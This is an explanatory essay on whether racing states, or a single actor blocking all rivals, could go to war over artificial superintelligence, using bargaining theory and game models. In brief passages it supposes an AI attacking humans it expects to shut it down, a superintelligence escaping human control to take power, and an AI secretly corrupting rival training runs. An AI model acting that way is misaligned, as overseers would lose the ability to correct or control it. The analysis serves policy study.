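# The risk of war when several states race to superintelligence and when one actor tries to block all rivals

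## The two situations and what is being compared

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Several American companies are openly working towards it, and some actors elsewhere also want to build it. Scholars of international relations and of AI safety have asked whether the attempt could lead to war. Much depends on who makes the attempt. Several states might pursue ASI at the same time, each afraid that another will get there first, or one actor might pull ahead and try to stop everyone else. Both situations give someone a reason to attack, but they differ in who has that reason and in how far the fighting would be likely to spread.

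### The prize

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, is a step on the way to ASI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Even so, AGI could lead to ASI quickly. An AI that can do AI research can help to build a better AI, which is then better at the research, and this loop (an "intelligence explosion") might put the first project far ahead of the rest.

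A state that fell behind would have most to fear from a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear-armed ones, without suffering unbearable losses. Scholars dispute whether AI could ever confer one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast, because during a slow climb other states could build their own projects or interfere with the leader's. ASI would also have to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent, since a country that expects to win a war will still avoid it if it would lose a major city. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. Their definition, taken from a forthcoming work by Coates, is stricter because it requires that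 the holder be able to keep the advantage indefinitely.

A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain such a lead has the same motive to attack as one that is right. With this danger in mind, Patell and Guest explore how the United States could reassure its adversaries, though they claim only that reassurance deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding war. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers may instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would leave them unprepared for the technology but also less inclined to fight over it.

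### A race between states

In a race, several states pursue ASI independently and each fears that another will get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a finishing line, which competition over GDP, for example, doesn't have. It adds that losing is much less frightening if the winner gains no decisive strategic advantage. Much of what newspapers call "the AI race" is therefore not a race in this sense. RAND (2026), the American research institute, compares AI competition to a pentathlon in which the race to develop AGI is only one of five events. Others concern military use and adoption across the economy, and a country could trail in those for years and recover.

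In one possible case, an American company that works closely with the Pentagon has a model that does most of its own research. China's best project is four months behind and has fewer chips. Chinese intelligence officers learn roughly what the American model can do, but cannot tell whether their engineers can close the gap. The Americans discover the spying and cut short their safety tests to finish sooner. Somebody in Beijing then asks the armed forces what it would take to shut down a data centre in Texas.

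The danger in that story would remain even if the company were entirely private. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It found that military researchers repeatedly linked the firm's abilities to the power of the American state.

### One actor blocks everyone else

Now suppose the American project finishes first. Its AI can break into most of the world's networks, and the president decides that nobody else may build one like it. The US government demands inspectors in every large data centre in the world. When other governments refuse, the AI secretly corrupts their training runs, and when one country moves its chips inside a mountain, the United States bombs the site. The United States has become a single blocker, meaning one actor that tries to prevent every other AGI or ASI project.

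The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares stopping all other AGI projects with letting them continue, and finds problems with both. Stopping them would be "risky or bloody" unless AI improves very fast. If nobody stops them, the number of AGIs will grow, and whoever attacks first will probably win.

A leading state that tried to block all rivals would have an army, a nuclear deterrent, and diplomats who could offer those rivals something in return for giving up. It would also have cities that the rivals could attack. A company might own the best AI but have no army. Its own government could be the first to try to stop it, and a foreign country it harmed might well retaliate against the company's home country instead of the company.

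The blocker could also be a super-individual, a single non-state agent: a person commanding an AI, an enhanced human, an upload (a human mind running as software), or an AI acting alone. *First human upload as AI Nanny* explores using an upload as a guardian against dangerous AI. According to the paper, the guardian need not be superintelligent and preferably would not be, because a superintelligent one would raise the same control problems again. Rendall and colleagues warn that an ASI could also escape human control and become the dominant power itself, an outcome nobody would choose. It is hard to threaten retaliation against an agent with no territory or population, and a fight between such an agent and the world's governments would not fit well into the usual categories of war.

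In practice the two situations overlap. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, so every state in the race would also act at times to block its rivals. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead recommends mutual restraint and assurance, which would keep the competition but remove the threats of attack.

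A would-be blocker may also provoke the race it hopes to avoid. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". They observe that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. The winner of a race can also soon start blocking its rivals, so the two situations are often earlier and later stages of the same contest.

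### The ladder of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from a corrupted file to the destruction of several countries. It helps to set the possibilities out as five steps:

1. Covert sabotage: secret damage to a project, for example through a bribed insider or poisoned training data, which the victim may take for an accident.
2. Damaging cyberattack: an attack through computer networks with effects too large to overlook, such as the loss of a data centre or of the power grid that feeds it.
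3. Kinetic strike on a facility: physical destruction by bombs, missiles or similar means.
4. Conventional war: sustained fighting between armed forces.
5. Nuclear war: the use of at least one nuclear weapon against an opponent.

States can skip steps when they escalate. Katzke and Futerman think that a state trying to stop a rival's project might choose cyberattack, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones, intended for limited use). A state that chose nuclear weapons would start at the highest step.

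Two people can seem to disagree about "conflict risk" when one is thinking of cyberattack and the other of war. Rendall and colleagues think states might well try cyberattacks, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, unless an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Readers of that account could therefore call the risk high or low depending on which step they mean.

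The lower steps also affect the higher ones, and the direction is not obvious. A state that can attack without nuclear weapons has a less terrible option. But Katzke and Futerman argue that this option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker expects, perhaps wrongly, a milder response.

Probability and severity can also rank the two situations differently. In an invented example, a race carries a 20% chance that somebody attacks, and one attack in twenty grows into nuclear war, so the chance of nuclear war is 1%. A single blocker is 80% likely to attack, but its targets are so weak that only one attack in a hundred grows that far, which gives 0.8%. An attack is therefore four times as likely with the blocker, though nuclear war is slightly less likely. If the nuclear war in the race stays limited and kills 10 million people, while the blocker's cornered target fires everything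 it has and 100 million die, the blocker is more dangerous by expected deaths. Those deaths, the probability of nuclear war multiplied by the toll, are 100,000 in the race and 800,000 with the blocker. A full estimate would add up the same product for every step of the ladder. Nobody knows the real figures, but a claim that one situation is "more dangerous" has to be a claim about one of these quantities.

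### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. A state can plan a preventive attack for months, but it decides on a pre-emptive attack during a crisis, when it may have only hours.

Bombing a half-built AI project would be a preventive attack. Leaders may also be quick to attack pre-emptively in a crisis over something else if they fear that a rival's AI can find their submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues note that this could happen even if the fear were baseless. They single out Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as a place where an AI race could help turn a crisis into war.

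The stronger side can have a preventive motive too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether states could be tempted to go to war either to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. A leader that strikes the runners-up before they can catch up, as a single blocker would, fits the definition as well as a laggard that strikes the leader.

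The literature does not distinguish "preemptive" from "preventive". Katzke and Futerman call an attack on data centres before ASI exists "preemptive", though it is preventive by the definition above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses "Preemption" in its game model for a world in which both states race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage, even if neither attacks.

### How far apart the projects stand

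The danger in both situations depends on how far apart the projects are. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly level. A wide gap has its own dangers, because a state that has given up hope of winning has more reason to attack than one that still expects to win, and only a clear leader could hope to block everyone else.

The gap is now small by public measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download with the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when the Chinese weights came out in early November. This method adds a day to the lag every day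 until a better open model appears, so the 93-day figure applies only to that date.

Other estimates are somewhat larger. In September, Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute put the Chinese lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) guessed that an earlier Kimi model was six months behind, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

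These comparisons leave out what the laboratories keep secret, which may matter most in a race. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI itself. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, also lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

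If the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 93 days as it used to make in nearly six months. If a gap halves in calendar time while progress doubles in speed, the gap in capability stays the same. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress requires AI to make researchers roughly ten times as productive, though Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A follower without the same internal tools could then fall far behind while its public models still looked close to the leader's. There is no sign of this so far in public measures, where the gap has narrowed since 2025.

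### Evidence about a war that has not happened

No state has yet gone to war over ASI, so every argument about the risk has to rely on theory or on evidence from other cases. Formal theory, including game models, can show that war follows from certain assumptions about power and trust, but not that those assumptions hold for the United States and China. Scholars of strategic studies examine which conditions have pushed governments towards preventive attack and whether AI would reproduce them. Answering the second question takes a lot of judgement. Patell and Guest remark that writers' views on the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI range from one extreme to the other.

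Analysis of a super-individual has to rely mostly on conceptual argument, because no state has faced anything like one. Such argument is useful for finding possibilities that others have missed, but poor for estimating how probable they are. Experts who argue from the same facts can also differ over where to look. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

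The most relevant historical evidence comes from arms races and attacks on other countries' weapons programmes, where leaders made real decisions with real consequences, though a data centre is an imperfect match for a reactor. Wargames can simulate the situations compared here more closely, but the players know that nobody will die. Forecasts give a specific number, but no one can score them until the event has happened or the deadline has passed. Governments' own conduct up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence of what leaders now believe and prepare for, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they learned that a rival was three months from superintelligence.

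## Bargaining theory and the causes of war

War harms even the winner, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on that outcome without fighting, which would leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual explanations don't show why wars happen anyway, because they give a state's reasons for fighting without explaining why it could not find a deal that both sides preferred. The same test applies to AI. If the claim is that China would attack because American ASI would be a disaster for China, one also has to explain why the United States, which would suffer from the war too, couldn't offer China enough to prevent it.

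In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

Unequal strength shifts the range of splits that both states prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If one state would win 80% of the time, war is worth $60 to that state and nothing to the other, so any split that gives the stronger state between $60 and $100 avoids the war. A lead in AI, however large, is therefore not enough to explain a war, because the weaker side should accept a worse deal.

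The argument assumes that the states can divide the prize, but ASI seems hard to divide because only one project can be first. Fearon thought that governments could nearly always find something to trade, such as money or concessions on another issue. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if the prize can't be divided, the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. They don't because the loser could refuse to honour the draw. The United States and China could in principle draw lots for the right to build ASI, but neither would trust the other to stop after losing.

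Bargaining between rational governments fails either because they hide information from each other or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose each state in the $100 example thinks it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then wants at least $55, and no split of $100 gives both that much. No deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%. Fully rational governments with the same information would not disagree like this, so in Fearon's account at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops or what an ally will do.

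Two governments could avoid a war by sharing what each privately knows about its own strength. But a government that wants a good deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other side discounts what it hears. On July 18, 1914, Germany's state secretary for foreign affairs wrote that the Russian government was certain to bluster. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A bluffer can make the same threats as a government that means them, so the serious government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself bring on the war.

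Sometimes a state would weaken its position by revealing what it knows. Just before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of winning at about half, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they were willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its army, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

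High costs of war make such disagreements less likely to prevent a deal. If two states were dividing $100 and war would cost each more than $50, both would prefer some deal to war even if each were certain of victory. Nuclear weapons raise the costs of war. However, Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide whether its country survives may consider the costs of even a terrible war small by comparison.

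### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem can also prevent a deal, even when governments have no secrets from each other. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, because no world authority exists to enforce the promise.

Fearon compares one form of the commitment problem, in which striking first brings an advantage, to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, suppose that a state wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 25% of the time if the other does. Each state then needs at least $55 to prefer peace to striking first, so again no split is stable. Peace breaks down when the gap between these two probabilities is larger than the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. Fearon doubts that this has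 often caused wars by itself. Even the European leaders of 1914, who had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger between humans and an AI that expects them to shut it down.

Preventive war arises from the same lack of enforcement. A rising state would promise a lasting, generous deal to avoid an attack while it is weak, but the declining state knows that its rival will want to renegotiate once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. China could therefore have a motive to attack an American ASI project if it expected to lose every later dispute, whether over Taiwan, trade or anything else,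 even if it were sure that the United States would never invade.

Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory. Such a shift can cause war even when each government has complete information about the other. War follows when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

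In his model, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war that would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, provided the states care enough about the future. If the war would destroy a quarter, the shift has to exceed 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. The speed of the shift also matters. If a state gains 30 points over thirty years, its chance of winning rises by only one point a year, so the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go. An intelligence explosion might compress the same shift into a few months.

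Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. An actor trying to block all rivals would face a similar choice. It would have to watch every country that could build a large data centre, for as long as anyone could use one to build superintelligence, and it might come to think that removing a hostile government would cost less than watching it.

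### A worked example

A small model shows how ASI could lead to a preventive war. A state and its rival compete for a prize worth 1 now and 4 later. The state would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner would take the whole prize in both periods. With probability *q*, the rival gets ASI before the later period, which lowers the state's chance of winning a war in that period by *d*. A war in either period reduces the state's payoff by *c*. The rival makes the offers, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, and the state can accept or fight.

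1. War today gives the state a chance *p* of winning 5, so it is worth 5*p* − *c*.
2. If there is peace today, the rival will later offer the state only what it could get by fighting then. That is 4*p* − *c* without ASI and 4(*p* − *d*) − *c* with it. The average is 4(*p* − *qd*) − *c*.
3. To buy peace today, the rival can hand over at most the whole of today's prize, which is 1. It would happily promise a larger share of the later prize as well, but it could not be trusted to pay.
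4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 4(*p* − *qd*) − *c*. The state fights if 5*p* − *c* is larger than this, which simplifies to *q* > (1 − *p*)/(4*d*).

On average, war would give the state a share *p* of today's prize, so the rival can add at most 1 − *p* by giving up all of it. If the state waits, it loses 4*qd* on average, because it may have to bargain later from a weaker position. Under the formula, the state fights when this expected loss is larger than 1 − *p*.

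Suppose *d* is 0.3. A state that is level with its rival (*p* = 0.5) fights if it thinks the rival has more than a 42% chance of getting ASI. The threshold is 17% for a leader guarding a monopoly (*p* = 0.8) and 58% for a laggard (*p* = 0.3). The leader's threshold is lowest because it already expects to get most of today's prize, so the rival has little left to offer it in return for peace.

The example shows why a single blocker could want to attack from a position of strength, a motive that the studies of preventive attack discussed later examine directly. Leaders aren't necessarily the most likely to start wars, though. A leader's rivals are further behind, so they are probably less likely to get ASI soon, whereas a laggard may think its rival is almost certain to get it.

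The cost of war appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, because a state that avoids a costly war today will get a worse offer later from a rival who knows that fighting is still costly. The cost cancels out only while the later offer is above zero. For the equal racer, costs up to 0.8 make no difference, and war disappears at 1.5. For the leader, costs up to 2 make no difference, and war disappears at 3. A cost of 4 removes war in both cases, whatever the value of *q*. War is then worth −1.5 to the equal racer and 0 to the leader, and the rival can beat either value by offering today's prize.

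### What drives the result

The thresholds of 42% and 17% depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how high *q* must be before each state fights when one assumption changes. War costs are small unless the row gives a figure.

| Version of the example | Equal racer (*p* = 0.5) | Leader (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| ASI lowers the odds by 0.1 instead of 0.3 | never fights | 0.50 |
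| The later prize is worth 40 instead of 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| War decides only today's prize and halves the rival's chance of ASI | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| The threatened state makes the offers, and war costs each side 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| War costs the state 4 | never fights | never fights |

The value of the later prize matters most. People who think ASI will decide the whole future should value it at far more than 4. At 40, even a small chance of rival ASI is enough for war, and a war cost of 4 would not change either state's decision. Much of the disagreement about preventive war over AI could come from different estimates of how much a war would destroy relative to what ASI is worth.

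It also matters whether a war would end the rival's chance of building ASI. Bombs can destroy chips, but the rival's engineers can rebuild a data centre and would still know how to train the model. If an attack only halves the rival's chance of ASI, both thresholds double. The example also understates the chance of peace by letting the rival make all the offers. If the threatened state makes them, it can keep what both sides save by not fighting, and Powell notes that this cushions it against a loss of power.

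However, the rival in the example is willing to give up everything it has today to avoid a war, which few real governments would do. The model also treats each state as one decision-maker, but Powell shows that leaders may turn down a deal that would be good for their country if winning a war would help them stay in office.

At best, the thresholds identify situations in which war becomes more likely, but they don't predict when a particular war will start. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

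### Can states tell who is ahead?

Both sides know the odds in the worked example, but with AI they probably wouldn't. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power, and two could go to war, each expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems.

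Some of this disagreement would come from secrets, such as models that a laboratory has trained but not released. Some would remain even if both sides shared all their information, because experts can draw different conclusions from the same test results. Fearon attributes the second kind of disagreement to the limits of human reasoning, so it falls outside his theory of fully rational states, but it could cause a war just as easily.

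The owner of a cyber weapon is in much the same position as Japan in 1904. A government that proves it can break into its rival's command network also shows the rival which vulnerability to fix, so the government can't use the capability to get a better deal without risking its loss.

A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments may let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this kind of automation. It might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

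With less time, states can make fewer offers and have fewer chances to correct a false impression. Fearon suggests that in 1914 the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until July 29. By then, weeks into the crisis, diplomatic and military steps had made it harder for Germany and Austria to back down. If AI systems could take the equivalent steps in minutes, a warning a few hours late might be useless.

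AI could also make misjudgement less likely. Rendall and colleagues say it might help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning. But they note that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced systems, and that governments may rely on AI too much under pressure. An AI adviser that is usually better than human advisers could still be worse in a nuclear crisis, because it would have few past cases to learn from and would face an opponent trying to deceive it.

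### What a visible lead would change

When one actor tries to block all rivals, the information problem probably disappears in some disputes, because both sides can see who would win and the weaker side should give way. For example, a country with a few thousand chips and no nuclear weapons would have little reason to think it could defeat a superpower armed with ASI.

Fearon shows that states can agree about who would win and still end up at war, because the stronger one doesn't know how much the weaker one is willing to suffer. Suppose a blocker values the complete shutdown of a rival's AI project at 100, and a compromise with inspections, which the rival would certainly accept, at 70. If war is worth nothing to the blocker, it will demand a shutdown only if it thinks the chance that the rival will fight is below 30%. If its lead makes war easy enough to be worth 50, it will make the demand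 at any chance below 60%. A bigger lead may make the rival more likely to give in, but it also makes the blocker willing to accept a higher risk of war.

The target might even fight a war it expects to lose, in the hope of gaining a reputation for being hard to subdue. Fearon gives the examples of two small nations, Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. The blocker also has to consider its reputation, because it must deal with every rival, and if it compromises with one, the next may hold out for the same terms.

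The lead also has to be visible. A blocker would want to exaggerate its strength to make others give up, but until its lead was secure, it would want to hide that strength to avoid being attacked. Other governments would know about both motives, so they might not believe what they saw.

Better information can even bring a war closer. Powell uses the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight than give him what he demanded. Similarly, clear proof of an American lead would show China that it was likely to lose a war today, which is a reason for peace, but also how much weaker it could soon become, which is a reason to fight before that happens. Much of China's uncertainty would then be about American intentions rather than the balance of power.

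A further difficulty is that the blocker wants other states to give up sources of power, so a country that surrenders its chips has less to bargain with next time. According to Powell, Fearon later found that states can go through a long series of such concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump can cause war. How big the jump must be depends partly on who makes the offers. If the state demanding the concessions also makes the offers, a jump of any size can be enough when both sides care sufficiently about the future. A blocker might therefore do better to ask for gradual limits on computing power than for the immediate closure of every large data centre. If ASI were only months away, though, the blocker might think it had no time for this.

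### Can a leader promise restraint?

If other states fear what the leading state will do with its future power, that state could promise restraint. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival ("trampling" them), even if it had AI that made this easy. The United States could make this promise without giving up its lead.

They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that the promise must still hold after AI has made the United States far stronger and richer. Its behaviour today may be a poor guide to what it would do then, and a penalty that would hurt it today may be trivial by then. The type-shift problem is that American intentions may change, either because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

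In one model, an adversary compares what it would lose in a preventive war with what it would lose if it were at the mercy of an aggressive leader in the race. If it would lose 20 in the war and 100 at the hands of an aggressive United States, it holds back only while it thinks the chance of a restrained United States turning aggressive is 20% or less. It might trust the current president's assurances and still attack because it is worried about the next president.

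One way to make a promise more believable is a costly signal, an action whose price reveals something about a government's intentions or changes its later incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- Tying hands: the government pays a price later only if it breaks its promise, such as the damage to its reputation after a public pledge.
- Sunk costs: it pays immediately, whatever it does later.
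- Installment costs: it pays in the future, whatever it does.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start and gets something back if it keeps its promise.

Sunk costs and installment costs cannot credibly signal restraint in this situation. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it is waiting for its chance to dominate. It would therefore accept any such cost that a restrained government would accept, so adversaries could not use these signals to tell the two apart.

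Tying hands and reducible costs can make a government's promise not to dominate its rivals credible, but in the basic model the penalty for breaking that promise must be at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from domination. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them.

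Patell and Guest suggest an escrow arrangement to create a larger penalty. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a place it did not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. It might try to take the chips back by force, but would then have to attack two targets at once. They admit that such ideas are far outside normal national security policy and that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to them today.

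Foreclosure guarantees are more ambitious because they would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI that lacked the necessary capabilities, or that refused to use them whoever gave the order. Such a guarantee would completely reassure any adversary that believed it. However, developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Foreign inspectors would have to check every known system and rule out secret ones. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would weaken the commitment problem. But the tools for verifying claims about AI are still at an early stage.

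More conventional measures might help a little. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Any such law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss a first strike by AI, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

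These difficulties are greatest if an adversary is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think that real adversaries would be less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, and an 80% chance that it would then trample China. Together these give a 28% chance of disaster, which is above the 20% limit in the earlier example. If American promises lower the last figure from 80% to 50%, the chance of disaster falls to 17.5% and China holds back. If China were certain of the first two points, the same promises would not be enough, because the last figure would have to fall to 20%. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would need to last only until then.

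Uncertainty about who would win a war today can therefore cause one, while uncertainty about whether a rival will ever gain a decisive advantage is a reason to wait. The second kind of uncertainty may not last. If evidence of an intelligence explosion built up, the leader would need to make its promises more convincing just as its growing power made them harder to believe. Efforts to reassure rivals can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might lead adversaries to think that such weapons were on the way.

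A single blocker could rely less on this helpful doubt. By the time it orders other countries to close their projects, they may know that ASI is possible and who has it, and they can infer something about the blocker's intentions from the order. The blocker could still promise to restrict only their AI projects and leave their governments alone. They would have to decide whether to believe that promise while they could still resist, knowing that they might lose that ability if they complied.

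## Game models of a race between states

The bargaining models start from a race that is already under way. Most formal work on ASI deals with states' earlier decisions about whether to race and how much caution to give up for speed. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In most of these models, states cannot attack each other, so war is included only as part of the harm from racing, if at all.

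### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work with a model of several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

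A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), where *µ* is the maximum capability, *e* the enmity and *n* the number of teams. If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

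With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning, but it adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, because the risk depends on the winner's safety level. In a crowded race each team is unlikely to win, so it loses less by being reckless.

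The race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and two teams with full enmity have a 67% chance of disaster instead of 50%. Openness about capabilities helps two states reach a deal to avoid war, but it also leads close rivals to drop their precautions.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning the race. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

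All these figures are for accidents, because the teams in the model can't attack each other. Even the most hostile team can only respond to a rival by going faster. The model is still indirectly relevant to war, because a state that expects its rival's carelessness to cause a global disaster has one more reason to stop the rival by force.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The table shows what one of them gets in two games, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

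| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get a payoff of 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 10 each. In the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, racing is better only if the rival races. Mutual restraint and a race are then both equilibria, and two states that would prefer mutual restraint may still race because neither trusts the other.

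The payoffs for the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman. Their printed table swaps the two unequal outcomes, but their text makes clear which is meant. The 12 in the prisoner's dilemma is invented. Racing alone is worth only 2 in the trust dilemma because, Katzke and Futerman argue, anyone who thinks ASI is powerful enough to be worth racing for should also expect the race to be terrible. It could provoke a great-power war, the winner might lose control of its ASI, and even a controlled ASI could give a few people enough power to end democracy in the winning country.

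If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But this conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50%.

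Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they think restraint has to depend on verification. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI treaty could avoid much of this problem because the necessary data centres would be visible from outside and states could keep the chips that run their military AI elsewhere. *Who's Driving?* (2025) also relies on inspection, arguing that outsiders can examine the software AGI depends on.

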